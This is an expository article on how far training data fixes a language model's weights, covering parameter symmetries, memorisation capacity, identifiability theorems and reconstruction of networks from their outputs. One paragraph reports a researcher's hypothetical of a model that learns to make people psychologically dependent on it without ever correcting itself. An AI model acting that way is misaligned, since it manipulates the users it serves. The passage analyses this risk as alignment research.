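# Overdetermination of neural network weights: how far the training data fixes a language model's parameters

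## What it means for data to determine a network's weights

A large language model is a neural network, which is a long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers set the numbers by training. A program runs the formula over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with what followed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The numbers are called parameters or weights, and the two terms are almost interchangeable.

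According to one view, a huge training corpus constrains a language model so heavily that it fixes most of the weights. The network is then overdetermined, meaning that there are more independent constraints than weights. This view has no canonical paper, and its best-known statement is a short blog post that defines none of its terms, so it has to be made more precise before anyone can test it.

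Text reaches the network as tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts it. After each prediction the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten. The average penalty is the loss. (Researchers also give it in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

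The corpus is a finite sample that theorists treat as drawn from a training distribution, a probability distribution over all the texts the same collection method could have gathered. A network can do well on the sample and badly on the distribution. In *A new Uncertainty Principle in Machine Learning* (2026), a network was trained to compute the determinant of a 3×3 matrix, a single number calculated from its nine entries. It closely matched 400 values from its training set but not 400 others. The claim about language models concerns the distribution.

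Training also involves chance. A random-number generator picks the starting weights and the order in which the program reads the text, and a number called the seed fixes all its picks. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also counts hardware as a source of randomness, and the seed does not control it. If the data determined the weights, neither the seed nor the hardware would affect the result. The claim is about next-token prediction, which is only one stage of training today, as *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* points out.

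### Fitting a line

The terms "constraints" and "unknowns" come from much smaller problems, such as fitting a straight line, y = ax + b, which has two parameters, the slope a and the intercept b. Suppose the true relation is y = 6x + 2 and each measurement of y is either 1 too high or 1 too low.

One measurement, y = 9 at x = 1, gives one equation, a + b = 9. Infinitely many pairs satisfy it, including (6, 3) and (1, 8), so the system is underdetermined. A second measurement, y = 19 at x = 3, adds the equation 3a + b = 19, and only a = 5 and b = 4 satisfy both. The data now fully determines the parameters, but they are wrong because the line fits the errors in both measurements exactly. A third measurement, y = 33 at x = 5, makes the system overdetermined because 5a + b = 33 contradicts the other equations, so no line passes through all three points. The usual remedy is to choose the line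 with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points, which has a slope of 6 and an intercept of 2⅓. This line misses all three points but is closer to the true line than the one through the first two.

Text is partly unpredictable, so a language model cannot predict every next token with certainty, and training it is also a search for the best compromise. The data determines the weights only if exactly one setting of them achieves that compromise.

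The constraints have to be independent. If someone had taken all three measurements at x = 1, they would have three equations but would still know only the sum a + b. Every line with the right sum would fit equally well, but these lines give different values away from x = 1. At x = 10, the line with a = 6 and b = 3 gives 63, while the line with a = 1 and b = 8 gives 18.

### A model that no amount of data can pin down

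Now replace the line by y = abx, with a true slope of 6 and again some noise in the measurements. This is about the smallest thing that deserves the name of a network: an input x, a weight a that multiplies it, and a weight b that multiplies the result. Its average squared error over the training distribution is

(ab − 6)² · E[x²] + σ²

where E[x²] is the average of x² and σ² is the variance of the noise, which no choice of weights can remove. The error depends on a and b only through their product. Any pair with ab = 6 reaches the minimum: 2 and 3, 1 and 6, −2 and −3, 0.001 and 6,000. On a graph with a and b as its axes these pairs form a curve, and the error is equally low all along it.

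Even a billion measurements will determine only the product ab, to many decimal places, and leave a itself undetermined. A small change in a shifts the prediction at x by bx times that change, and a small change in b shifts it by ax times that change. These sensitivities, (bx, ax), equal x times (b, a), so every data point constrains the weights along the same direction, and a billion equations have rank one. Because data points can outnumber independent constraints, comparing the number of tokens with the number of parameters cannot by itself show how many weights the data fixes.

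Real networks contain this pattern many times over. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet describes it for networks of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive sum and turn a negative one into zero. Scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down the weights out of it to compensate leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A change like this, which preserves the output on every possible input, is called a parameter symmetry. Murfet regards these built-in symmetries as rather dull, and the claim can fairly be read as being only about the freedom that remains once they are set aside. On that reading, y = abx supports the claim, because the only quantity left after discounting the rescaling is the product ab, which the data fixes.

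### Three questions

"Determined by the data" can mean at least three things, and the toy examples already pull them apart:

- Does the data fix the weights?
- Does it fix the outputs on ordinary text, the kind that the training distribution commonly produces?
- Does it fix behaviour elsewhere, on inputs that the training distribution produces very rarely or never?

For a given architecture, data that determined the weights would also determine the network's output for every input. The converse is false, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In y = abx, the data can determine the product ab, and therefore the output for every x, without determining a or b. Data can also determine the output for some inputs only. In y = ax + b, three measurements at x = 1 determine the output at x = 1 but not at any other x.

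Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, draw similar distinctions for language models. They use "parameter non-identifiability" to mean that different weights compute the same function. Functional non-identifiability arises when the training distribution gives some openings of a text zero probability. The standard measure of fit, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. It does not depend on how a model continues an opening that never occurs, so two models can both fit perfectly and still continue that opening differently.

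Reizinger and colleagues tested this on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each training string was a run of the letter a followed by an equally long run of the letter b. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. No continuation of the prompt "abaa" can fix its order, but one can still even out the counts. The trained network evened them out on 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. Two other networks, which received additional training on either helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts. The loss on ordinary strings therefore did not determine how a network would handle these prompts, which is known as underspecification. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies that come from a network's architecture and training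 method rather than from the data.

The weights matter even when two networks compute the same function, because further training acts on the weights and can affect the two networks differently. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. If the toy model y = abx is trained further, towards a slope of 7, a small step changes the product ab at a rate proportional to a² + b². That sum is 13 for the pair (2, 3) and 37 for the pair (1, 6). Both pairs give the same output for every input, but the network with weights 1 and 6 starts learning the new slope nearly three times as fast.

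### Why "free" needs a tolerance

Moving along the curve ab = 6 doesn't change the loss at all. Apart from symmetries, real networks seldom have directions like this, because nearly every change to the weights alters the loss by some amount, perhaps in the eighth decimal place. A free direction is therefore defined as a change to the weights that raises the loss on the training distribution by less than a stated tolerance. Allowing no rise would make the claim that the data determines the weights true by definition, because hardly any change would be free, while allowing a large rise would make it false by definition, because every change would be free.

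How precisely the data determines a weight can depend heavily on the tolerance, as a model with a rare input shows. Let y = ax + bz, where z equals 1 in one example out of 10,000 and 0 in all the others. If b is wrong by an amount d, the average squared error rises by d²/10,000. Unlimited data determines b exactly, because only one value minimizes the error. At a tolerance of 0.01, however, b can be wrong by almost 10 in either direction, and at a tolerance of one millionth by almost 0.1. When z is 1, an error of 10 in b changes the output by 10.

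Reizinger and colleagues prove a comparable result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a simple artificial text source for which earlier work had shown that a model that fits it perfectly has this ability. For any tolerance, however small, they construct a second distribution whose KL divergence from the first is within that tolerance but which gives the wrong answer to an in-context learning prompt. To do this, they change the probabilities of the two most likely answers on a few sequences that end in such a prompt. A long enough prompt is so improbable that this change barely affects the KL divergence. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not whether training would ever reach one.

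There is no agreed tolerance for language models. A sensible choice would be the difference in loss between two training runs that differ only in their random seed, since developers would normally regard the resulting models as equally good.

### The claim and its rival

The best-known version of the claim comes from jbetker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a post based on almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. According to the post, nearly every model with enough weights and enough training on the same dataset "converges to the same point", and the dataset alone determines behaviour. The evidence is that, among image generators, large convolutional networks produced the same images as transformers, and models that build an image piece by piece produced the same images as diffusion models, which start from noise and refine the whole picture.

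This is evidence about outputs, because the weights of a convolutional network and a transformer don't correspond and so cannot be equal in any useful sense. The "point" on which the two networks converge can only be in the space of outputs. The post also gives no measurement of how close the images were.

Other papers come close to this claim but don't make it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment, argues that the data distribution shapes the structures inside a model and that these determine its behaviour. This could be true even if the data left much about the weights undetermined. *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression* found that pretraining brings language models close to a theoretical limit on compression for predicting text, which suggests little waste. It also found that openly available models compress differently from one another.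 Those models probably differed in both their data and their training recipes, so the comparison cannot show whether one dataset would lead to only one model.

The argument that few weights stay free is that a network can keep lowering its loss by putting spare weights to use. After learning a general skill with a fraction of its weights, it can use some of the others to learn the next most useful skill. When there are no more skills to learn, it can still memorise text. Much of the text on the internet can't be inferred from anything else, such as dates, names and the wording of particular pages. The experiments summarised in *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* found that models with more parameters memorise more text.

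That is a good reason to expect the weights to be in use, but a weaker reason to expect the data to determine them. A network without the capacity to memorise all its training data might memorise one set of pages under one random seed and a different set under another. Its weights would then differ between runs, even though every weight was in use.

The rival view accepts that bigger networks predict better but explains it differently. It holds that extra weights mostly help by letting training search more widely, which makes it more likely to find a simple solution that fits the data. This solution may need far fewer weights than the network has. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lends this view some support, since according to the paper many of a network's parameters take no part in its computation. Supporters also appeal to the lottery ticket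 hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task alone. A bigger network would then contain more candidates for this smaller network.

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, call the lottery analogy intuitive but misleading because it treats the subnetworks as if each learned in isolation. Their explanation, summarised in *Lottery Tickets are Misleading!* (2026), is that widening a network adds dimensions to the loss landscape, through which gradient descent can escape poor solutions. On this account, size still helps the search, but success doesn't depend on one small subnetwork, so there is no particular reason to think that most of the finished network's weights are idle.

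*How To Think About Overparameterized Models* shows that if a network has more parameters than data points and can fit every point, the weights that fit perfectly form a surface with at least as many dimensions as there are surplus parameters. Where training ends on that surface depends mainly on the starting weights. The post's example fits a line to 100 noisy points with a true slope of 1. Counting each point's error as a parameter gives 101 parameters for 100 equations, and training produced a slope of 1.046. Splitting each error into many smaller ones made the surplus far larger, but training then produced a slope of 1.031, and the two lines looked identical. So even a large surplus of parameters can leave the part of the answer that people care about nearly fixed.

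### Why people argue about it

The question matters partly for practical reasons. If the data fixes most weights to a tight tolerance, engineers cannot shrink a model much without making it worse, but if most weights are free, much of the memory and electricity that models use is avoidable. The answer also affects reproducibility. When a laboratory trains two models on the same text with different random seeds, its test results for one apply to the other only to the extent that the data, rather than the seed, determined them.

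People disagree more about how much room a model has for behaviour that nobody trained. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that training's bias towards simple solutions helps abilities generalise beyond the training data, but does much less for good values. Suppose a model has learned to compute logarithms but also to expect, wrongly, that the answer begins with a 2. Its wrong answers will contradict other results or break code that relies on them, so a capable model can trace the error and stop making it. A model might instead learn to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it where it can. Since this causes no wrong calculations or failed code, the model has no comparable occasion to correct itself.

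## Counting training tokens against parameters

The simplest argument that the data fixes the weights compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Each token in the corpus is a prediction target and counts as one equation, and each weight is one unknown. Current models have hundreds or thousands of equations per unknown, so the data seems to determine every weight.

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for this comparison because the institute published the training text and code along with the weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training a version with 7 billion parameters on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, then on 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then on 50 billion more to prepare it for long documents.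 The total of 6.08 trillion comes to about 870 tokens per parameter. A straight line has two parameters, so the same ratio would mean fitting it to about 1,740 measurements.

### Tokens per parameter

The ratio of tokens to parameters comes from planning how to use a fixed amount of compute. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues worked out which split gives the lowest loss, in what researchers call the Chinchilla paper, after the model they trained. They found a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers still use as a unit. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), for example, gives some training budgets as multiples of it. At that ratio, using slightly more compute for either parameters or tokens lowers the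 loss equally, but the calculation doesn't measure how many tokens it takes to determine a weight.

Developers have since trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, mainly because a small model is cheaper to run. The figures below come from Ettinger and colleagues; Marin, a project that develops language models in the open; Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes a research model trained close to the Chinchilla ratio; *Apertus 1.5* (2026); and *ÜberWeb* (2026), which compares several companies' models.

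| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (largest) | 25 billion | 0.63 trillion | 25 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 180 |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 200 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 2,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 |
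| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 |

By this count, even Delphi has 25 equations per unknown, and the LFM model has nearly a thousand times as many per unknown. Longer training seems to make models more sensitive to changes in their weights, but we can't tell from the ratio how much more sensitive.

### The same count in bits

Counting each token as one equation weights predictable and surprising tokens equally, so bits are a better unit. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's predictions to encode a text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss on that text. Multiplying the average loss per token by the number of tokens therefore estimates how much information a corpus contains beyond what the trained network can predict.

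Recent open models finish training with a loss of roughly 3 bits per token. *Manacá-1B* (2026) reports a final loss of 2.07 nats, or just under 3 bits, for a Brazilian-Portuguese model on text held back from training. The Marin team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a much larger model, which is about 3.2 bits if the unit is the usual nat (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The loss per token depends on the language and on how the text is split into tokens, so 3 bits is only a rough guide to Olmo 3. At that rate, Olmo 3's 6.08 trillion tokens contain about 18 trillion bits.

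The comparison also depends on how much information a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training networks on strings with no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704, and knowing one string doesn't help predict another. The researchers then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the trained network's predictions. A string the network has not learned still takes 704 bits, while one it has memorised perfectly takes almost none. The amount memorised is the total reduction in bits across all the strings.

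They repeated this with larger and larger sets of strings, on networks built like the early language model GPT-2 with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The networks memorised small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total memorised eventually stopped rising, and the level it reached is the network's capacity. One network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits (equivalent to about 36,000 strings), or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for networks trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, and Morris and colleagues summarise the result as about 3.6. These are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings.

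If the figure also holds for a network hundreds of times larger, Olmo 3 7B can hold about 25 billion bits, and its training corpus contains around 700 times as many. This ratio is close to the ratio of tokens to parameters only because a token happens to carry about as many bits as a parameter can hold. Even if all 16 bits of every weight could store text, the corpus would contain about 160 times as much information as the weights could hold.

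Other experiments give lower capacities. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested factual knowledge by training networks on short biographies of invented people with random names, birthdays, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Each person's details carry about 50 bits, so they could use the accuracy of a network's predictions to calculate the least it must have stored. Networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter if they met each fact 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit if they met it 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these results with those of Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used small transformers and random labels, found only 0.78. A lower capacity makes the corpus larger relative to what the weights can store, so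 the disagreement does not weaken the case that there is enough data to fill them.

It is less clear whether training fills the weights to capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text, and each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the networks' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they added a special token to the useful passages, as a web address might mark a reliable source, capacity fell only by a factor of two. Much of the web is junk and many facts on it are rare, so a network trained on it may store far fewer facts than its weights could hold.

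### When the data exceeds capacity

A network already filled to capacity with random strings can fit more only by forgetting some of them or storing them less exactly. Real text, however, has patterns. Morris and colleagues found that as the amount of real text approached the networks' capacity, their predictions on new text got worse. Once the text exceeded capacity, these predictions improved rapidly, while the networks retained less about individual passages. The researchers suggest that a network without room to store passages separately has to store what they have in common.

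For Olmo 3 7B, a capacity of 25 billion bits spread over 6.08 trillion training tokens would come to 0.004 bits per token. The model could memorise some passages word for word, but hardly anything about the average passage. There is always more text to memorise, as the argument that few weights are free requires. However, the measurements don't show how much of the capacity general patterns take up, or whether two training runs would use it to store the same information.

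The 18 trillion bits measure what the model could not predict, and much of that is like measurement error, so most of the bits are not information about the weights either. When someone fits a line to independent noisy measurements, quadrupling the number of measurements halves the uncertainty in the slope, which adds one binary digit of precision. A million measurements therefore give only about ten more binary digits than one, though a record of their errors could run to millions of bits. So 18 trillion bits is roughly an upper limit on the information Olmo 3's corpus could provide about the model's weights, and the true amount may be far lower.

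Doubling the storage from 16 to 32 bits per weight added only 0.32 bits of capacity per weight, and Morris and colleagues conclude that networks do not use most of the extra bits to store data. Even in a network that has memorised as much as it can, the memorised strings account for only three or four of the 16 bits in a typical weight. The training data might still determine the other bits without being stored in them, or the random seed might determine them. The capacity measurement cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

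### Counting independent constraints

A corpus can contain any amount of information and still leave a weight free if none of it bears on that weight. The standard tool for checking this is the matrix of output derivatives, or Jacobian. It has one row for each output that the network gives on the training data and one column for each weight. The entry in row i and column j is

J_ij = ∂f_i / ∂w_j

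which is the rate at which output i changes as weight j changes. If δ is a list of small changes to the weights, the outputs change by approximately Jδ. The rank of J is the number of independent rows, leaving out any row that a combination of the others would reproduce. With P weights and rank r, there are P − r independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any output on the training data, at least for very small steps.

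In the toy model y = abx, with a = 2 and b = 3, measurements at x = 1, 2 and 5 give the rows (3, 2), (6, 4) and (15, 10). All three are multiples of (3, 2), so the rank is one. The direction (2, −3) remains free, because 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0.

The number of rows depends on what one counts as an output. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which for Delphi has 128,256 entries. Counting each probability as a separate output raises the number of equations per parameter for Delphi from 25 to more than three million, even though the corpus is the same. In either case, the rank cannot exceed the number of parameters.

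Training text is also repetitive. Ettinger and colleagues included extra copies of higher-quality text in Olmo 3's corpus, and a second copy of a page adds almost the same rows as the first. Different pages can overlap nearly as much. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on a birthday 1,000 times, in at most 50 different wordings, those repetitions supplied at least 1,000 equations for a single fact.

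The matrix for Olmo 3 7B would have 7 billion columns and at least 6 trillion rows, too many to write out. Its rank also would not show how tightly the data constrains each weight. A weight that matters in one example out of 10,000 adds as much to the rank as a weight that matters in all of them, though the data constrains the first weight much more loosely.

### Selecting a class of weights

Baldi (2024), in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, criticises the old rule that a model should have no more parameters than training examples. The reason the rule fails also undermines the idea that enough examples must fix every parameter.

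In one of Baldi's constructions, each unit in a chain receives a 0 or 1 and either passes it on unchanged or reverses it. A chain of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, but the whole chain can only return its input or reverse it, depending on whether the number of reversing units is even or odd. A single example, such as an input of 1 that should give 0, determines which of the two is correct. That still leaves 2⁹⁹ settings, which are all correct for every possible input, so no further example can narrow the choice.

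Baldi calls such groups of settings equivalence classes. The data has to determine the class but not the particular setting within it. If a network has e classes, selecting one takes log₂ e bits. Baldi proposes comparing the information in the data with this number, instead of comparing the number of examples with the number of weights. For the chain, selecting a class takes 1 bit regardless of the chain's length.

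For a transformer, e is far larger, as the capacity experiments imply. A network that can memorise any one of 2ᴹ different sets of strings must be able to compute at least 2ᴹ different functions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, log₂ e for Olmo 3 7B is at least 25 billion, and it cannot exceed 112 billion, the number of bits in the model's weights at 16 bits each. So a language model has far less freedom than Baldi's chain suggests. The 18 trillion bits in the corpus exceed even the upper figure, although the part that bears on the choice of class may not exceed it.

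Another of Baldi's constructions does occur inside language models. If a network multiplies its input by a matrix B and then by a matrix A, the two matrices affect the output only through their product AB. For any invertible matrix C, replacing A by AC and B by C⁻¹B changes the weights but not the product, since ACC⁻¹B = AB. Transformers contain such products in their attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Each head in the largest Delphi model has such a product, with an inner dimension of 128, so C has 128², or 16,384, entries that can vary. With 42 heads in each of 51 layers, this gives about 35 million independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output at all.

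That refutes the claim that data fixes every weight, but it barely weakens the claim that data fixes most of them, because 35 million is only 0.14% of Delphi's 25 billion parameters. If most weights are free, it must be mainly because changing them alters the output only slightly, not because the changed network is exactly equivalent.

Baldi's argument carries over only in part to models that cannot fit their corpus exactly. In the chain, one example permanently rules out the wrong class, but a single token of unpredictable text rules out almost nothing, so evidence for one class over a similar one builds up slowly. Two classes may also differ so little in loss that a finite corpus never separates them. However, no amount of noisy data can distinguish between settings within a class, because they all give the same prediction for every text.

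### A compromise instead of a solution

When noisy equations outnumber the unknowns, least squares replaces them with a smaller set, one for each parameter. The best line in the earlier example misses its three points by ⅔, −1⅓ and ⅔, so it satisfies none of the original equations. But the misses add up to zero, and so do the misses multiplied by their x values. These are the two new equations, and together they mean that no small change to the intercept or the slope would reduce the error. Fitting a line to a million points would still give only two equations, because a line has two parameters.

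A trained language model is a similar compromise, in which each weight suits some passages at the expense of others. At a minimum of the loss, Olmo 3 7B would satisfy 7 billion conditions, one per weight, and every condition would be an average over the whole corpus. A single passage has little effect on such an average. Morris and colleagues predict from their experiments that at 100 or more tokens per parameter, a model's loss on an average passage can no longer be used to tell whether the passage was in the training data.

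Seven billion conditions may not be enough to determine 7 billion weights, because these conditions can also repeat one another. For y = abx with a true slope of 6, the condition for a is b(ab − 6) = 0 and the condition for b is a(ab − 6) = 0. Except where both weights are zero, the two conditions reduce to ab = 6. Fitting this model to many noisy measurements therefore gives more equations than weights, but still doesn't determine a and b individually.

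Developers usually stop training a language model before its loss reaches a minimum. The loss of Manacá-1B was still falling when its training ended, and Ettinger and colleagues stopped the main stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 5.5 trillion tokens, though they had planned its schedule for 5.93 trillion. When training stops early, the 7 billion conditions hold only approximately, and the final weights depend partly on the initial weights and on when training stopped.

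## Recovering a network's weights from its outputs

A training corpus gives only noisy evidence about the ideal output, and only for the texts it contains. Suppose instead that someone knew a network's exact output for every possible input. No amount of data could remove any freedom the weights still had, so that remaining freedom is the least that any training corpus could leave.

### Reordering and rescaling units

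The following network has one input, x, and two ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + 3 · ReLU(2x − 8)

At x = 5 the units give 4 and 2, so the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14. Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, changes only the order of the terms in this sum, which is the permutation symmetry. The rescaling symmetry allows us to multiply the first unit's input weight and bias by 10 if we divide its outgoing weight by 10. The unit then computes ReLU(10x − 10), which is 40 at x = 5, and still contributes 0.2 × 40 = 8 to the output.

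The graph of f is flat up to x = 1, has a slope of 2 from there to x = 4, and has a slope of 8 after that. The position of each kink gives the ratio of a unit's bias to its incoming weight. The change in slope, 2 at the first kink and 6 at the second, gives the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The graph therefore gives four quantities for six weights, leaving only the scales of the two units undetermined.

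A ReLU unit's scale can take any positive value, so each unit adds a dimension along which the weights can vary without changing the network's outputs. A layer of n units also has n! orderings, but these are separate points and add no dimensions. They matter mainly to researchers who compare separately trained networks and must first match up their units.

### When the output determines the weights

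Mathematicians first settled the question for tanh units, which turn any sum into a number between −1 and 1 along a smooth S-shaped curve. Rescaling doesn't work for these units. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit changes nothing. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992 about networks with one layer of such units:

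f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

The theorem requires that no aᵢ or bᵢ is zero, and that no two units have the same b and c, or the same b and c with both signs reversed. If two networks meet these conditions and give the same output for every x, they can differ only in the order and signs of their units. With two units, eight settings of the weights give the same output, and changing the weights continuously from one setting to another would change the output along the way.

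Each condition excludes a redundancy. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its other weights don't affect the output. If two units have the same b and c, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Weights picked at random have zero probability of breaking a condition, but training doesn't pick weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may favour redundant networks because they are simpler.

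Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to any number of layers, and Fefferman published the full proof in 1994 as *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. The output then determines the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, up to order and signs. The theorem requires that:

- no weight or constant is zero;
- the constants within a layer all differ in absolute value;
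- the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a fraction of whole numbers with a denominator of at most 100 times the layer's width.

The condition on ratios comes from the proof, which extends the output to complex inputs, where tanh goes to infinity at evenly spaced points. For a unit in the first layer, the spacing of these points gives the size of its weight, and their position gives its constant. Infinitely many points from the next layer cluster around each of these points, so the layers appear as nested patterns. The condition rules out two units whose points interleave like the odd and even numbers, because they would look like a single unit.

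Almost all lists of real numbers meet these conditions, but weights stored in a computer may not. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Dividing any such weight by another of equal or smaller magnitude gives a fraction with a denominator below 256, so the condition on ratios fails in every bfloat16 network with three or more units per layer. The weights of such a network may still be unique, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

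*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) and *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) give exact conditions for deep networks whose units apply a polynomial instead of tanh. For almost every polynomial of high enough degree, the output of a network without constants inside its units determines the weights up to reordering if and only if no unit is inactive or redundant. An inactive unit is one whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, and a redundant unit has the same incoming weights as another in its layer.

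### Reconstructing a ReLU network from its kinks

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) turned the idea of reading weights from kinks into a working method. When a network has two inputs, each kink becomes a line across the plane of possible inputs, and with more inputs, a surface. A unit is active on one side of this boundary and outputs zero on the other. The boundary of a first-layer unit is flat, while that of a deeper unit bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, because the earlier unit switches on or off there.

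The method requires only choosing inputs and observing outputs. It searches along long random lines for points where the output's slope changes, then finds enough nearby points on the same boundary to fit an equation to it. If distant points that satisfy the equation are also on a boundary, the boundary is flat and belongs to a unit in the first layer. The coefficients of the equation are that unit's weights, up to scale and sign. To find the next layer, the method follows the remaining boundaries until they cross known ones, where they bend. The size of each bend gives the weight between the two units, and comparing several bends determines the signs.

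Rolnick and Körding tested this on small networks, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. They recovered first-layer weights very accurately in networks with up to four layers, and most second-layer weights in two-layer networks, but the method fails when noise is added to the outputs.

The method could not recover some weights because it works only if the boundaries of connected units cross. For example, one unit might be active only when x is above 4 and feed a unit in the next layer that is active only when x is below 1. The weight between them multiplies a zero when x is 4 or below, and feeds an inactive unit when x is above 4, so a small change to it doesn't affect the output. Changes other than permutation and rescaling that leave the output the same are called hidden symmetries. In ReLU networks, they occur in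 a sizeable region of weight space.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, list other causes, such as a unit that is never active and a later layer that erases distinctions made by an earlier one. To see how common hidden symmetries are, they generated 5,000 random networks of each size and computed the rank of the matrix of output derivatives at many inputs. Among networks of depth 4, the share with the highest possible rank, and so probably no hidden symmetries, was 25% at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the shares at the same widths were 1%, 3% and 5%. The test is strict, because a single free weight is enough to fail it. The networks were also tiny and untrained.

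In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, some region of weight space has no hidden symmetries. In that region, the only free dimensions are the scales, one per hidden unit, which make up about 0.1% of the total if each unit has 1,000 incoming weights. They also found regions where hidden symmetries remain even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function.

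### Counting a transformer's symmetries

A transformer of a common size has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, and 32 attention heads of size 128 in each layer. The width is the number of values that represent each token between layers. Each layer has about 202 million weights. The attention heads have 67 million of these, in four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has the other 135 million, in three 4,096 × 11,008 matrices. The 32 layers together have 6.5 billion weights.

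An attention head scores pairs of tokens, and the scores determine how much information passes from one token to another. To compute a score, the head multiplies one token's vector by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, which gives two vectors of 128 numbers, and takes their inner product. The scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, so, as in Baldi's construction, an invertible 128 × 128 matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them. The query and key weights can therefore vary in 16,384 dimensions without changing the scores. The value and output matrices, which determine what information passes, also act only through their product, which adds another 16,384 dimensions. With 32 heads, each layer has 2 × 16,384 × 32 = 1,048,576 such dimensions, or 0.52% of its number of weights.

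Most current models have about half this freedom because they use rotary position encoding to represent how far apart two tokens are. This encoding treats the 128 numbers in a query or key as 64 points, each in its own plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations come between the query and key matrices, so an inserted matrix and its inverse cancel only if the matrix commutes with the rotations. Only matrices that rotate and stretch each plane separately do this, and they have two free numbers per plane. The query-key product therefore has 128 free dimensions per head instead of 16,384, and the total falls to 528,384 per layer, or 0.26%.

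Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that the only other symmetry of an attention layer is reordering its heads. They assume that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads always compute the same scores. In many models, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The heads in such a group must also share one transformation, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out for the value-output product. A model with eight groups would therefore have a quarter of the freedom of one with 32 separate heads.

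Another large symmetry extends across all layers. Each layer adds its results to a running vector of 4,096 numbers per token, called the residual stream. Rotating this vector throughout the model does not change the output if every matrix connected to the stream changes to compensate. The transformation has to be a rotation (or a reflection) because a normalisation step divides the vector by its typical size before each layer uses it. Rotations preserve that size, so rotating before or after the step gives the same result, as *ARO* (2026) explains. Tran and colleagues note that this is strictly true only for RMSNorm, one kind of normalisation.

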